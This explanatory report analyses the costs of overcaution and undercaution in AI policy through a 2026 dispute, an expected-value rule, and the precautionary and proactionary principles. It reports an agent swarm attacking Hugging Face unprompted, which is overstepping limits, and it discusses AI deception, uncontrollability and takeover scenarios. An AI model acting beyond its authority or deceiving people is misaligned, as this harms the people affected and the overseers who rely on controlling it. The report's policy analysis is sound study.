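# How optimists weigh the costs of being wrong about catastrophic AI risk

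## Two ways to be wrong about AI risk

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence think it could bring about an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Others oppose strong restraint on the technology because they think such a catastrophe is unlikely, think the benefits are worth the risk, or doubt that restraint would achieve anything. This report calls all of these opponents optimists. Both the optimists and those who want restraint may be wrong. Governments and companies have to act before anyone knows who is right, so much of the argument is about how bad each mistake would be and which one a society should rather risk making.

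### The dispute of September 2026

The argument reached the White House in September 2026. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the company and its rival OpenAI were racing to build AI systems they could not control. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), echoed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. Both statements appear in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

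On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) called for AI development to slow, but not halt. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI systems now help to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and progress had become drastically faster since roughly the summer. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to accepting the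 evaluators whatever its rivals did.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that rivals Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis said the details needed work. Altman acknowledged that restraint has a downside but called pacing "well worth this cost", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

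President Trump rejected the warnings. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters in Ireland, as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). On 14 September he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that emergency legislation would mean losing the race to China.

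Neither side has won since. At the end of November, Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) may become. Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, but in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought it was still unclear what their AI policy would be.

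### Four cases and two errors

Amodei and Trump drew opposite conclusions from the events of the same summer. Neither could postpone the choice, because letting development continue is also a decision.

A restriction here means anything that holds AI back, from a light measure such as an outside audit to a heavy one such as a pause (a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying the most capable systems). Let C be the cost of the restriction and L the loss in a catastrophe. There are four cases, since society may or may not restrict AI and a catastrophe may or may not be coming.

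| | A catastrophe would come without the restriction | No catastrophe would come |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | Society pays C, and escapes L if the restriction works | Society pays C for nothing: overcaution |
| Do not restrict | Society loses L: undercaution, if the restriction would have worked | Society pays nothing and loses nothing |

Overcaution is the error of restricting AI when no catastrophe would have happened. Undercaution is the error of leaving AI unrestricted when restriction would have prevented a catastrophe. If the catastrophe would have happened either way, leaving AI unrestricted was not an error, and a restriction would only have added C to L.

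Overcaution is hard to recognise even afterwards. If a country restricts AI and no disaster follows, nobody can tell from that alone whether the restriction prevented a disaster or was unnecessary. Undercaution may be obvious after a disaster, if there are survivors.

The table simplifies by using a single loss, L, although disasters vary in severity. The Irish Times' *'I told you so' will be too late*, a column first published by the Financial Times, described three futures. In the first, the fears prove grossly exaggerated. In the second, a survivable disaster shocks governments into regulating, much as thalidomide led Britain to regulate drugs in the 1960s. In the third, something truly catastrophic happens. One can run the table again for the survivable disaster, using a smaller L and a separate probability.

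### The decision rule

A common way to weigh such cases is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Let p be the probability of catastrophe without the restriction, and let r be the share of that probability that the restriction removes. The value of r ranges from 0, if the restriction never prevents a catastrophe, to 1, if it always does.

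Without the restriction, the expected loss is

p × L

With the restriction, the probability of catastrophe falls to p × (1 − r), and society pays C whatever happens. The expected loss is then

C + p × (1 − r) × L

Restricting is the better choice when this second sum is smaller than the first. Subtract p × (1 − r) × L from both, and the rule that remains is to restrict when

p × r × L > C

C is not multiplied by a probability, because society bears it whether or not the restriction turns out to have been needed. When optimists complain that their opponents treat caution as if it had no downside, they are saying, in effect, that their opponents have left C out of the inequality.

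Dividing both sides by r × L turns the rule into a threshold for p. This is the break-even risk, the probability of catastrophe at which the costs and benefits of the restriction are equal:

break-even risk = C / (r × L)

Suppose a restriction causes a loss of 1 unit, a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, and the restriction reduces the probability of catastrophe by a tenth. The break-even probability is 1 / (0.1 × 1,000), or 1 percent. At that probability, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 without the restriction and 1 + 0.009 × 1,000 = 10 with it. People should therefore favor the restriction only if they think the probability is higher than 1 percent.

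The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the break-even risk depends on r. If the restriction removes half of the danger, the break-even risk falls to 0.2 percent. If it removes a hundredth, the break-even risk is 10 percent. If it removes a thousandth, the break-even risk is 100 percent, and if it removes any less, no probability of catastrophe would justify the restriction. L matters as much, and people's estimates of it differ by far more than a factor of ten, because its size depends on whether the lives of possible future people count.

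In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to picturing AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. The rule can accommodate this as long as p is the chance of disaster if development goes ahead without the restriction in question. If developers voluntarily become more careful, p falls and the case for compelling them weakens.

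### How far apart the estimates are

People in the field publish numbers for only one of the four quantities, p, which they call p(doom). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support these numbers. There is a separate dispute over whether such figures can guide policy at all.

The lowest estimates come from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a project that uses AI forecasters to estimate the chance of AI disasters of various sizes, which Harford (2026) described in October in *The problem with P(doom)*. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in 2026 that 10 percent was "not unreasonable", but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. In September 2026, Hubinger put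 the risk above 10 percent within a decade. The highest estimate came the same month from Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who put the risk at 70 percent without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*.

These estimates aren't directly comparable because they cover different events and deadlines. AIRO's forecasters estimated the chance of about a billion people dying, which is far more likely than everyone dying, so their figure for extinction would presumably be even lower. Shendruk also changed Hubinger's deadline from "within the next decade" to "by 2030".

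The estimates also differ in their conditions. In the decision rule, p is the chance of catastrophe if nobody imposes the restriction. Williams's estimate has roughly that form, and his condition suggests that he expects regulation to help and so thinks r is well above zero. Hubinger attached no such condition, so if he expects governments to reduce the danger, his p under the rule is higher than the number he gave.

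The break-even risk in the worked example is 1 percent. AIRO's figure for 2030 is below that, and Hubinger's is at least ten times that. But if the restriction removed only a thousandth of the danger, even Williams's 70 percent would not be enough to justify it. So a person's p alone doesn't determine which policy they should favour.

### Three grounds for optimism

An optimist can oppose a restriction because they think the probability of catastrophe (p) is low, the cost of the restriction (C) is high, or the restriction would barely reduce the risk (r is near zero). Any one of these reasons is enough if it holds strongly, and different evidence counts against each.

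Trump's "hoax" remark is a claim that p is low. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a milder version of this claim when he called the risks overblown. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, found a related claim among Trump's allies in Silicon Valley, that somebody has manufactured the panic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has spoken of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". This claim is about the motives of the people giving the warnings, so it may be a reason to discount their testimony, but it doesn't make the systems any safer.

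The systems' behavior bears on p more directly, and the two camps disagree about it less than their posts suggest. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* noted that Hubinger himself said the risk from current models is low. His 10 percent estimate concerns their successors, which nobody can test yet.

Someone can argue that C is high, because restraint would mean giving up large benefits, while granting that p is far from negligible. Amodei, who wants to slow down, makes this argument as strongly as any optimist. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and his own father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, each year of delay means more deaths that AI could have prevented. Trump pointed to a different loss, saying that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies. C also depends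 on the restriction. A ban would sacrifice far more than a six-week postponement, so someone who rejects the ban for that reason can consistently accept the postponement.

People can think r is near zero no matter how much they fear AI. The usual argument is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, Chinese companies will build the same dangerous systems instead. Amodei partly agrees, since he thinks democracies can slow down only as far as their companies' lead allows. Another argument, which doesn't depend on a rival, is that delay is useless because nobody can do anything useful with the extra time. Amodei thought this about the pause that some people proposed in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He likens studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He has since become more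 worried, and his estimate of r has also risen. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

Some remarks from that September fit none of the three. Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and Vice President JD Vance said that anyone building Frankenstein should stop. Both men were objecting to government compulsion, a position consistent with any value of p.

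Because p, r and L multiply, someone can think catastrophe is likely and still have reason to oppose a restriction. Suppose they put the chance of catastrophe at one half but expect the proposed restriction to remove only a thousandth of the danger. With C at 1 and L at 1,000 as before, p × r × L is 0.5, which is less than C, so they should favour speed. Amodei's position is a milder example. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" (by pausing he means a halt), partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but in the same essay he argues for slower progress. A halt and a slowdown differ in both r and C, so a slowdown can pass the rule even if a halt fails it.

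Conversely, someone who puts p at only 0.4 percent but thinks a restriction would remove half of it gets a product of 2 and should restrict. The case for restraint also doesn't depend on extinction. The *Irish Times* column supports a slowdown because rogue agents taking over large parts of the internet would be bad enough. L is far smaller for such a takeover, but a reader who thinks it much more probable than the end of humanity may still find that the product exceeds C.

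## The precautionary and proactionary principles

To use the inequality, a government needs a value for p, and nobody can measure the chance that a technology will cause a disaster it has never caused before. Regulators of chemicals, crops and drugs faced this difficulty long before AI. One response is to decide in advance who has to prove what, and what happens until they do. The precautionary principle is a family of such rules, under which a serious possible harm justifies restraint before anyone has proven the harm. The philosopher Max More wrote the proactionary principle to replace it. Under his rule, the freedom to innovate is the default, and people must count the harms of a restriction along with those of the technology. Some opponents of AI regulation reason from More's principle, and others from a similar one called permissionless innovation.

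### Weak and strong precaution

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard example of weak precaution. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This means they can't treat an unproven p as zero, but they still have to weigh C when deciding whether a measure is justified. Principle 15 doesn't specify who must supply the proof, and it is compatible with restricting only when p × r × L exceeds C.

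The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a January 1998 meeting of 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists at Wingspread, the Johnson Foundation's headquarters. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) reports that they called for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if science has not fully established cause and effect. They left out the Rio Declaration's conditions that the harm be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective. They also put the burden of proof on the "proponent of an activity, rather than the public". They complained that existing policies gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove which product had hurt them.

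Taken literally, the Wingspread statement would justify almost any restriction on AI, because nobody can prove that a general-purpose technology is harmless. Critics add that restrictions can do harm too, so the strong version of the precautionary principle rules out the measures it calls for. But the signatories also asked decision makers to examine every alternative, including no action, in an open process involving the people who might be harmed. Max More later included almost the same two requirements in his proactionary principle.

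### More's ten components

The proactionary principle grew out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist group that More chaired. (Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome biological limits such as aging.) More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, began with a draft of seven factors. By July 2005 the list was longer, and *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) announces nine components but lists ten. More (2005), in *The Proactionary Principle*, an almost final version that he sent to a mailing list that November, merged two of these and added one on tradeoffs. The ten components are then:

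1. Guard the freedom to innovate. Whoever proposes a restriction has the burden of proof.
2. Use objective methods. Decision makers should forecast by an explicit, published procedure that rests on science and not on public emotion, with disinterested experts, review panels and a devil's advocate (a person whose job is to argue the opposite case).
3. Be comprehensive. They should compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count both the opportunities lost by giving up a technology and the risks of whatever people would use instead.
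4. Be open. Everyone with a stake in the decision should be able to contribute to it.
5. Simplify. The method should be no more complex than it has to be.
6. Prioritize and triage. In choosing among remedies for side effects, people come before other species, health before the environment, immediate threats before distant ones, proven threats before hypothetical ones, and irreversible harms before passing ones.
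7. Apply measures proportionally. Restriction is an option only if the harm is both probable enough and severe enough. Decision makers should discount the harm if people can adapt to it, and keep the restriction in proportion to the probable effects.
8. Respect tradeoffs. People weigh values differently, so they should make their own tradeoffs where they can.
9. Treat symmetrically. Natural and technological risks deserve the same standard, and the benefits of technology count in full.
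10. Revisit and refresh. Every decision should come with a trigger for reopening it once conditions may have changed.

More also prefers compensation to prohibition. In the July text he takes this preference from the common law, under which people who injure others are liable in proportion to the risk they could have foreseen. He compares precaution to a court order that stops an activity without a hearing and leaves nobody liable for any damage the order causes.

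The first component of the proactionary principle always puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they lose whenever the evidence is too thin to settle a question. This makes it hard to accept More's (2006) description of the principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution. Most of the other components are more neutral, and someone who wants to slow AI down could accept explicit forecasts, a devil's advocate and a review date without giving anything up.

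Max More's case against precaution is much stronger against the Wingspread statement than against the Rio declaration. He calls all versions of the precautionary principle inadequate and complains that their supporters shift the burden of proof and treat regulation as harmless. But Rio's signatories did not shift the burden, and they asked for cost-effective measures. More's position differs from Rio's less than either camp's rhetoric suggests, and mostly over what to do while the risks are uncertain.

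### Fuller, Lipinska and Thierer

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick, and Veronika Lipinska made More's principle bolder in their 2014 book *The Proactionary Imperative*. More accepts risk for the sake of the benefits, whereas Fuller welcomes it as an opportunity. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, an interview about the book, he summed up the proactionary attitude as "No pain, no gain". He thinks experiments, simulations and clinical trials cannot replace what people learn by using a technology in the world, so gaining that knowledge involves some harm. He wants advocates to focus less on minimizing risk and more on working out adequate compensation for the inevitable errors. Precaution would remain only as a side constraint, which its supporters would have to justify case by case.

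Fuller also gives the state a larger role than most transhumanists do. A reviewer quoted on the publisher's page for Fuller and Lipinska's book recommended it to readers who want collectivist and democratic strategies for human enhancement.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, focuses on the legal default, meaning whether innovators need official approval before they launch anything. In *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that if they do, the public will get fewer services, worse goods, higher prices and slower growth. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he compared the two defaults to a red light and a green light. He granted that many hybrids lie between them, and he used both "proactionary" and "permissionless" to mean the green light.

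Before a launch, More wants decision makers to forecast, compare alternatives and listen to a devil's advocate, while Thierer wants innovators to go ahead without asking permission. In the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, his threshold is that experimentation should proceed unless the technology poses "a concrete, near-term threat", and targeted laws should handle specific abuses. According to Winter and Bullock's summary in *Radical Optionality*, his approach to AI would have the government enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself through "soft law", meaning standards and guidelines that nobody can enforce in court.

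| | Who has to prove their case | What happens until they do | Harms that nobody has demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Nobody in particular | Governments may take cost-effective measures | They count if serious or irreversible |
| Strong precaution | The innovator | Restraint | They count whatever their size |
| More | Whoever wants to restrict | Innovation, with forecasts and reviews | They rank below proven harms |
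| Fuller and Lipinska | Whoever wants precaution in a particular case | Innovation, with compensation for victims | People discover them by taking risks |
| Thierer | Whoever wants to restrict | Innovation under existing law | They justify nothing unless concrete and near |

### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission bomb might get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and that the reaction might spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone. His colleague Hans Bethe calculated that the burning gas would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion supplied it, so the reaction would die out. Further calculations gave the same result, and the United States exploded the first bomb in July 1945.

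Once the physicists had this answer, none of the principles gave much reason to stop the test over the risk of igniting the atmosphere. The principles differ over what should have happened before then. Under strong precaution, the test has to wait until its proponents have shown that the air will not burn. The physicists did roughly this, but in secret, and the people whose lives were at stake had no say. Weak precaution also supports doing the calculation first, because it takes very little effort compared with the harm it guards against, the end of the world.

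Under More's rule, anyone who wanted to stop the test would have borne the burden of proof, and almost nobody outside the project knew it existed. His second component would have helped more than his first, since a devil's advocate could have raised Teller's worry and a review panel could have checked Bethe's figures. Thierer writes about private innovators, not secret weapons programs, but his threshold would have been a poor guide. The threat was speculative before the calculation, and if it had been real, no court would have survived to hear claims. Fuller's preference for learning in the real world would have been fatal if Teller had been right.

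Even an innovator's proof of safety depends on its assumptions. In 1954 the designers of the American Castle Bravo bomb expected about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that the lithium-7 in the fuel would stay inert. They were able to correct the theory afterwards, but nobody would have survived to correct a similar mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

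### Making viruses more transmissible

In 2011 two laboratories, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The researchers hoped to learn which mutations to watch for in the wild. Critics feared the viruses would escape from the lab. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for some experiments of this kind, and it lifted the pause in December 2017 under a new review procedure.

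No calculation like Bethe's can settle this case, because p depends on how often people make mistakes and how far the virus would spread afterwards. Strong precaution bans the work, since nobody can prove that a laboratory will never leak. More's principle puts the burden of proof on the opponents, who have some evidence because researchers caught SARS in laboratories in 2003 and 2004. Those infections show that dangerous viruses escape, but not how likely an escape is to start a pandemic. More would then discount the harm by how well people could adapt to it, for example with vaccines, and would probably favor stricter safety rules over a ban. Thierer might count the same accidents as a concrete threat.

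Compensation works badly for catastrophes because no laboratory could pay for a pandemic that killed millions of people, and it is hard to imagine an insurer offering full cover. Fuller would have to accept either that some harms are beyond compensation or that the state should pay for them. If the state paid, the victims' own governments would bear the financial loss from a risk the laboratory took.

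The danger from AI is more like that of the ferret experiments than that of the bomb. It depends on how people build and govern the systems, as Amodei's objection to the dice metaphor implied, and researchers have no equation that would let them rule it out.

### What More's principle allows when the harm is extinction

More's seventh component allows restriction only when a harm has "both significant probability and severity", each judged separately. The decision rule instead multiplies p by L, so a large enough L can make up for a tiny p. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a ban would remove the whole risk, and L is ten million times C. Then p × r × L is ten times C, and the rule favors the ban. Under More's seventh component, nobody would consider the ban unless one in a million counts as a significant probability.

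He gives no number for "significant". If it means significant given the stakes, a very small chance of extinction qualifies, and his principle is nearly equivalent to the inequality. In his summary he favors measures "proportionate to the probability and magnitude of impacts", which supports this reading. If the word instead means a fixed level, such as 1 percent, the principle permits an experiment with a half percent chance of ending humanity.

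Some of his other provisions favor restraint. The discount for adaptation doesn't apply to extinction, since nobody can adapt to it, and he ranks irreversible harms above temporary ones. But he uses that ranking only to choose among remedies, and in the same component he ranks proven threats above hypothetical ones. That puts the threat of extinction at a disadvantage, because it can't be proven by precedent.

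More's principle can forbid something that might cause extinction, but only if those who want to forbid it first show that the probability is significant. The physicists could have shown this if Bethe's calculations had come out differently. For AI there are only estimates such as Hubinger's 10 percent. That is a high probability of everyone dying, but More wants forecasts to come from an explicit procedure based on available science, and he could fairly answer that an expert's personal estimate doesn't. Supporters of a restriction would then lose because the burden of proof is on them, even if Hubinger is right. Compensation, More's usual alternative to prohibition, would also fail, since extinction leaves nobody to pay or receive it. Some writers respond by reserving precaution for catastrophes and using ordinary cost-benefit analysis for lesser risks.

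Fuller avoids the problem by denying that p is above zero. In a 2016 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he compared worry about existential risk to Pascal's wager, in which the threat of eternal damnation outweighs any doubt that God exists. He claimed that humans are not powerful enough to build something that could annihilate all of humanity, and not so weak that they could never recover from their errors. His model is Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation who asked how to rebuild after a nuclear war that killed a quarter to a half of the world's people. Fuller argues that such planning has benefits even if the catastrophe never happens, and his example is the internet, which he traces to plans for communicating after a nuclear attack. This may be a good argument for preparing to rebuild, but people who had lost control to a superintelligence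 might not get the chance to rebuild that survivors have once a war ends. Fuller's argument depends entirely on his two claims about human strength and weakness, and he gives no evidence about AI to support them.

### More's 2023 essay and Wood's reply

More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 essay, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He argued that people should give the possible benefits of superintelligence as much attention as the dangers, and that precautionary regulation prevents the trial and error by which people learn. He shares this emphasis on trial and error with the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. To judge the danger, he used the writer Rohit Krishnan's list of eight conditions, under which an AI would have to have real intelligence, be agentic, able to act in the world, uncontrollable and unique, have an alien morality, improve itself and deceive people.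 If all eight are necessary, one multiplies their probabilities, which gives about 0.4 percent when each is 50 percent.

In *The rise of AI* (2023), the British futurist David Wood raised three objections to More's essay. The first was that More offered only two choices, to stop AI out of fear or to hurry toward its benefits. Wood imagined travelers who see a lush valley across a dangerous river. They can turn back or plunge in, but they can also look for a safer crossing or build a bridge, which is what Wood means by responsible development.

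More denied the charge in a comment under Wood's post. His own essay had recommended measures that would slow AI down compared with doing nothing, and he wanted courts to hold developers and users liable for harm, supported by insurance and product recalls. He wrote that a presumption in favor of innovation "is not saying that no one should do anything to be cautious". This answers the objection as Wood stated it, but they still disagree about whether anyone should be able to stop a developer before the harm occurs.

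Wood's second objection was to multiplying the probabilities. A hacked or misconfigured AI could do enormous damage without having an alien morality or deceiving anyone, so the eight conditions describe only one route to catastrophe, and the probabilities of the different routes should be added. Adding double-counts cases in which several routes lead to disaster at once, but this makes little difference when the probabilities are small. Ten independent routes at 0.4 percent each would give a total of about 3.9 percent. More conceded much of this. He had felt uneasy about multiplying and had ended up listing obstacles to disaster without doing so. He still thought a list of obstacles mostly suited the specific scenario of AI doom, but he agreed that adding made sense for the full range of risks. Wood's method is the right one for the decision rule, because p there covers every catastrophe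 that the restriction might prevent.

The third objection was that regulation should depend on the scale of a possible failure. Wood would let people make and learn from local mistakes, which he calls harm, but wants a different approach to global ones, which he calls ruin. More replied that regulators do not behave as Wood hopes. He named the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the classic example of damaging regulation, and warned that industries often capture the agencies that oversee them. This is a reason to expect a high C, and perhaps a low r, from a central AI agency. It doesn't show that liability would work better against ruin. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster a thousand times larger than one that would bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would take effect earlier, because an insurer has to set a price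 before any damage occurs, but the insurer can go bankrupt too.

### Who argues from these principles now

More has come to put greater weight on the harm delay could cause. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author sides with the transhumanists, covers a January 2026 online debate between More, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others. More stressed the risk of *not* using artificial general intelligence, which he thinks could save everyone alive today from dying of old age. Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centers in countries that broke it.

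In American policy debates, Thierer's terms are easier to find than More's. In March 2025, in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer called precaution the "mother, may I" approach. ECAEF's *How America risks regulating itself* applies the same contrast to the states, where legislators introduced more than 600 AI bills in 2024 and hundreds more in early 2025. It attributes the bills more to anxiety than to evidence of harm. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, cites Thierer in arguing that lawmakers often legislate on AI without enough justification.

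When these writers reject the precautionary principle, they usually mean the strong version. In ECAEF's account, precaution restricts deployment until innovators can prove safety, which is much closer to the Wingspread Statement than to the Rio Declaration. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir had already objected to this habit in a paper described in the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*. They thought some policymakers in the United States and Britain were presenting precaution as Luddism to advance a libertarian agenda.

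Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) defended the strong version in *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, where they invoked the precautionary principle by name and wanted AI companies to bear the burden of proof. Amodei's proposals of September 2026 are closer to the Rio Declaration. He wants restraint before anyone has proven that a catastrophe is coming, but he doesn't ask companies to prove their systems harmless before they continue.

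## Whether precaution creates risks of its own

Hunt and Yampolskiy want AI companies to prove that their systems are safe. But a government that stops those companies also takes risks, and it can't prove that its policy is harmless. Because of this kind of problem, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein concluded in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong precautionary principle leads "in no direction at all".

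### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein takes the strong principle to demand regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He requires only that the risk be scientifically plausible. His argument then runs:

1. The principle forbids every option that carries a plausible risk of serious harm.
2. Every option carries such a risk, including strict regulation, light regulation and doing nothing.
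3. So the principle forbids every option.
4. A principle that forbids every option can't tell anyone what to do.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. Under the old limit of 50 parts per billion, arsenic might have been killing more than a hundred people a year, so the principle forbids keeping that limit. A proposed limit of 10 would have cost over $200 million a year. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency feared that such costs would close water companies and leave people to dig wells with even more arsenic. The expense could also kill by making people poorer. Sunstein cites an estimate of one death for every $7.25 million spent on regulation, which would mean almost 28 deaths a year. He doesn't endorse the figure, but a plausible risk is enough for the strong principle to forbid the new limit too.

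A defender might reject the first premise by arguing that the principle applies to technologies, not to government rules about them. The Wingspread signatories did put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. But arsenic from a private well is just as poisonous if a regulation led people to dig the well, so the defender needs a reason to ignore the resulting deaths.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, assume nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. An optimist who looks only at the risks of regulation makes the same kind of mistake.

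Sunstein calls weak versions of the precautionary principle, such as the Rio Declaration's, unobjectionable. His argument therefore doesn't show that Amodei's proposals are incoherent, though they could still do harm.

### Four types of risk-risk tradeoff

A risk-risk tradeoff is a case in which reducing one risk raises another. In their 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*, Graham and Wiener use "target risk" for the danger a policy is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for the danger it creates. They distinguish four types of tradeoff, based on whether the new harm is of the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of the book, sets out the four types, and Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, gives examples that fit each.

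| Type | New harm | People harmed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same kind | Same | A vaccine rekindles the disease it was meant to prevent |
| Risk substitution | Different kind | Same | Estrogen, taken after menopause to protect the bones and heart, causes cancer |
| Risk transfer | Same kind | Different | Airbags save adults in car crashes but kill children |
| Risk transformation | Different kind | Different | A ban on asbestos prevents cancers but leaves cars with worse brakes, so more people die on the roads |

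By 1997 passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children, according to government figures that Wiener cites. He warns that some claims of countervailing risk are exaggerated, and he is almost sure that three decades of American risk regulation had done more good than harm. He also points out that a countervailing risk counts only if it adds to the danger people would have faced anyway. Workers who remove asbestos may get hurt, for example, but they might also have been hurt in another job.

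All four types could occur with AI. A pause would cause a risk offset if it let danger build up and then released it all at once. It would cause a substitution if it left people exposed to a pandemic that better AI would have stopped. A transfer could only be to people born later, because a catastrophe that kills everyone already threatens every living population. A pause would cause a transformation if governments built a surveillance system to enforce it and later rulers used that system to oppress their citizens.

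### Fourteen ways a pause could do harm

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying AI's benefits. They fall into three groups.

**The campaign can do harm whether or not it succeeds.** Governments that hear that AI is dangerous may conclude that it is strategically important and race harder to develop it. Some campaigners may turn to violence, and the issue may become too polarized for sensible legislation. AI companies and officials may unite against the campaign and stop listening to safety researchers. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, the researchers who gave them may lose credibility with the public.

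A pause may fail to stop dangerous work. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. Badly written rules may add paperwork without improving safety. The work may move underground or abroad, or continue in military laboratories. Countries that signed an agreement to stop may also continue in secret, and accusations of cheating could lead to conflict.

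A pause in AI development could do harm even if it works. It may cause a recession, which would make people more pessimistic and more willing to fight over existing resources. It may also prolong other dangers, create an oppressive system of enforcement, allow advances in chips and algorithms to accumulate, or become permanent.

In the decision rule, most harms in the second group lower r, while a recession adds to C. The accumulated progress could make an AI catastrophe more likely than without the pause. In that case r is negative, and a larger L makes the pause a worse choice.

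**Accumulated progress.** Bostrom thinks a pause in AI development could end in a sudden jump in capability, which could be riskier than steady progress. Suppose a government forbids companies to train more capable models, but chips and algorithms keep improving. If these improvements together triple what a company can do with its computing budget each year, after three years it can do 27 times as much. When the pause ends, it can use all of that in its next model. Without the pause, companies would have built models at 3 and 9 times the original level, and people could have found their faults and adapted to them. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can govern it.

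However, this jump would probably take AI no further than it would have gone by then without a pause, and safety researchers would have had three more years. The world would miss out on experience with the models in between. How much that matters depends on how much researchers can learn about dangerous models from weaker ones, and Amodei used to think they could learn very little.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a ban that also covers computing infrastructure and research on better algorithms. If the ban worked, little progress would accumulate, but governments would have to police far more than the training of a few large models.

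Pausing AI could shift its development to military projects, because a government that imposes a pause is likely to exempt national security. The army and intelligence agencies could then keep building advanced AI while civilian companies couldn't, and engineers and chips may move to the exempt projects. Bostrom expects this to bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, perhaps less competent work on alignment, and a greater danger that someone uses AI to seize power. But armies would develop AI even if there were no pause, so Wiener's point about asbestos workers applies, and only the extra military work counts against the pause.

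Inspectors enforcing limits on AI development might at first need to watch only a few enormous data centers. If algorithms keep improving, a dangerous model will need fewer chips, and inspectors will have to watch smaller and smaller computers. Officials with the power to inspect almost any computer could use it against journalists or political opponents, and might keep it after the danger had passed. Bostrom fears this could lead to a more totalitarian future. That outcome is much more plausible under a permanent worldwide ban than under a six-month halt at the largest companies.

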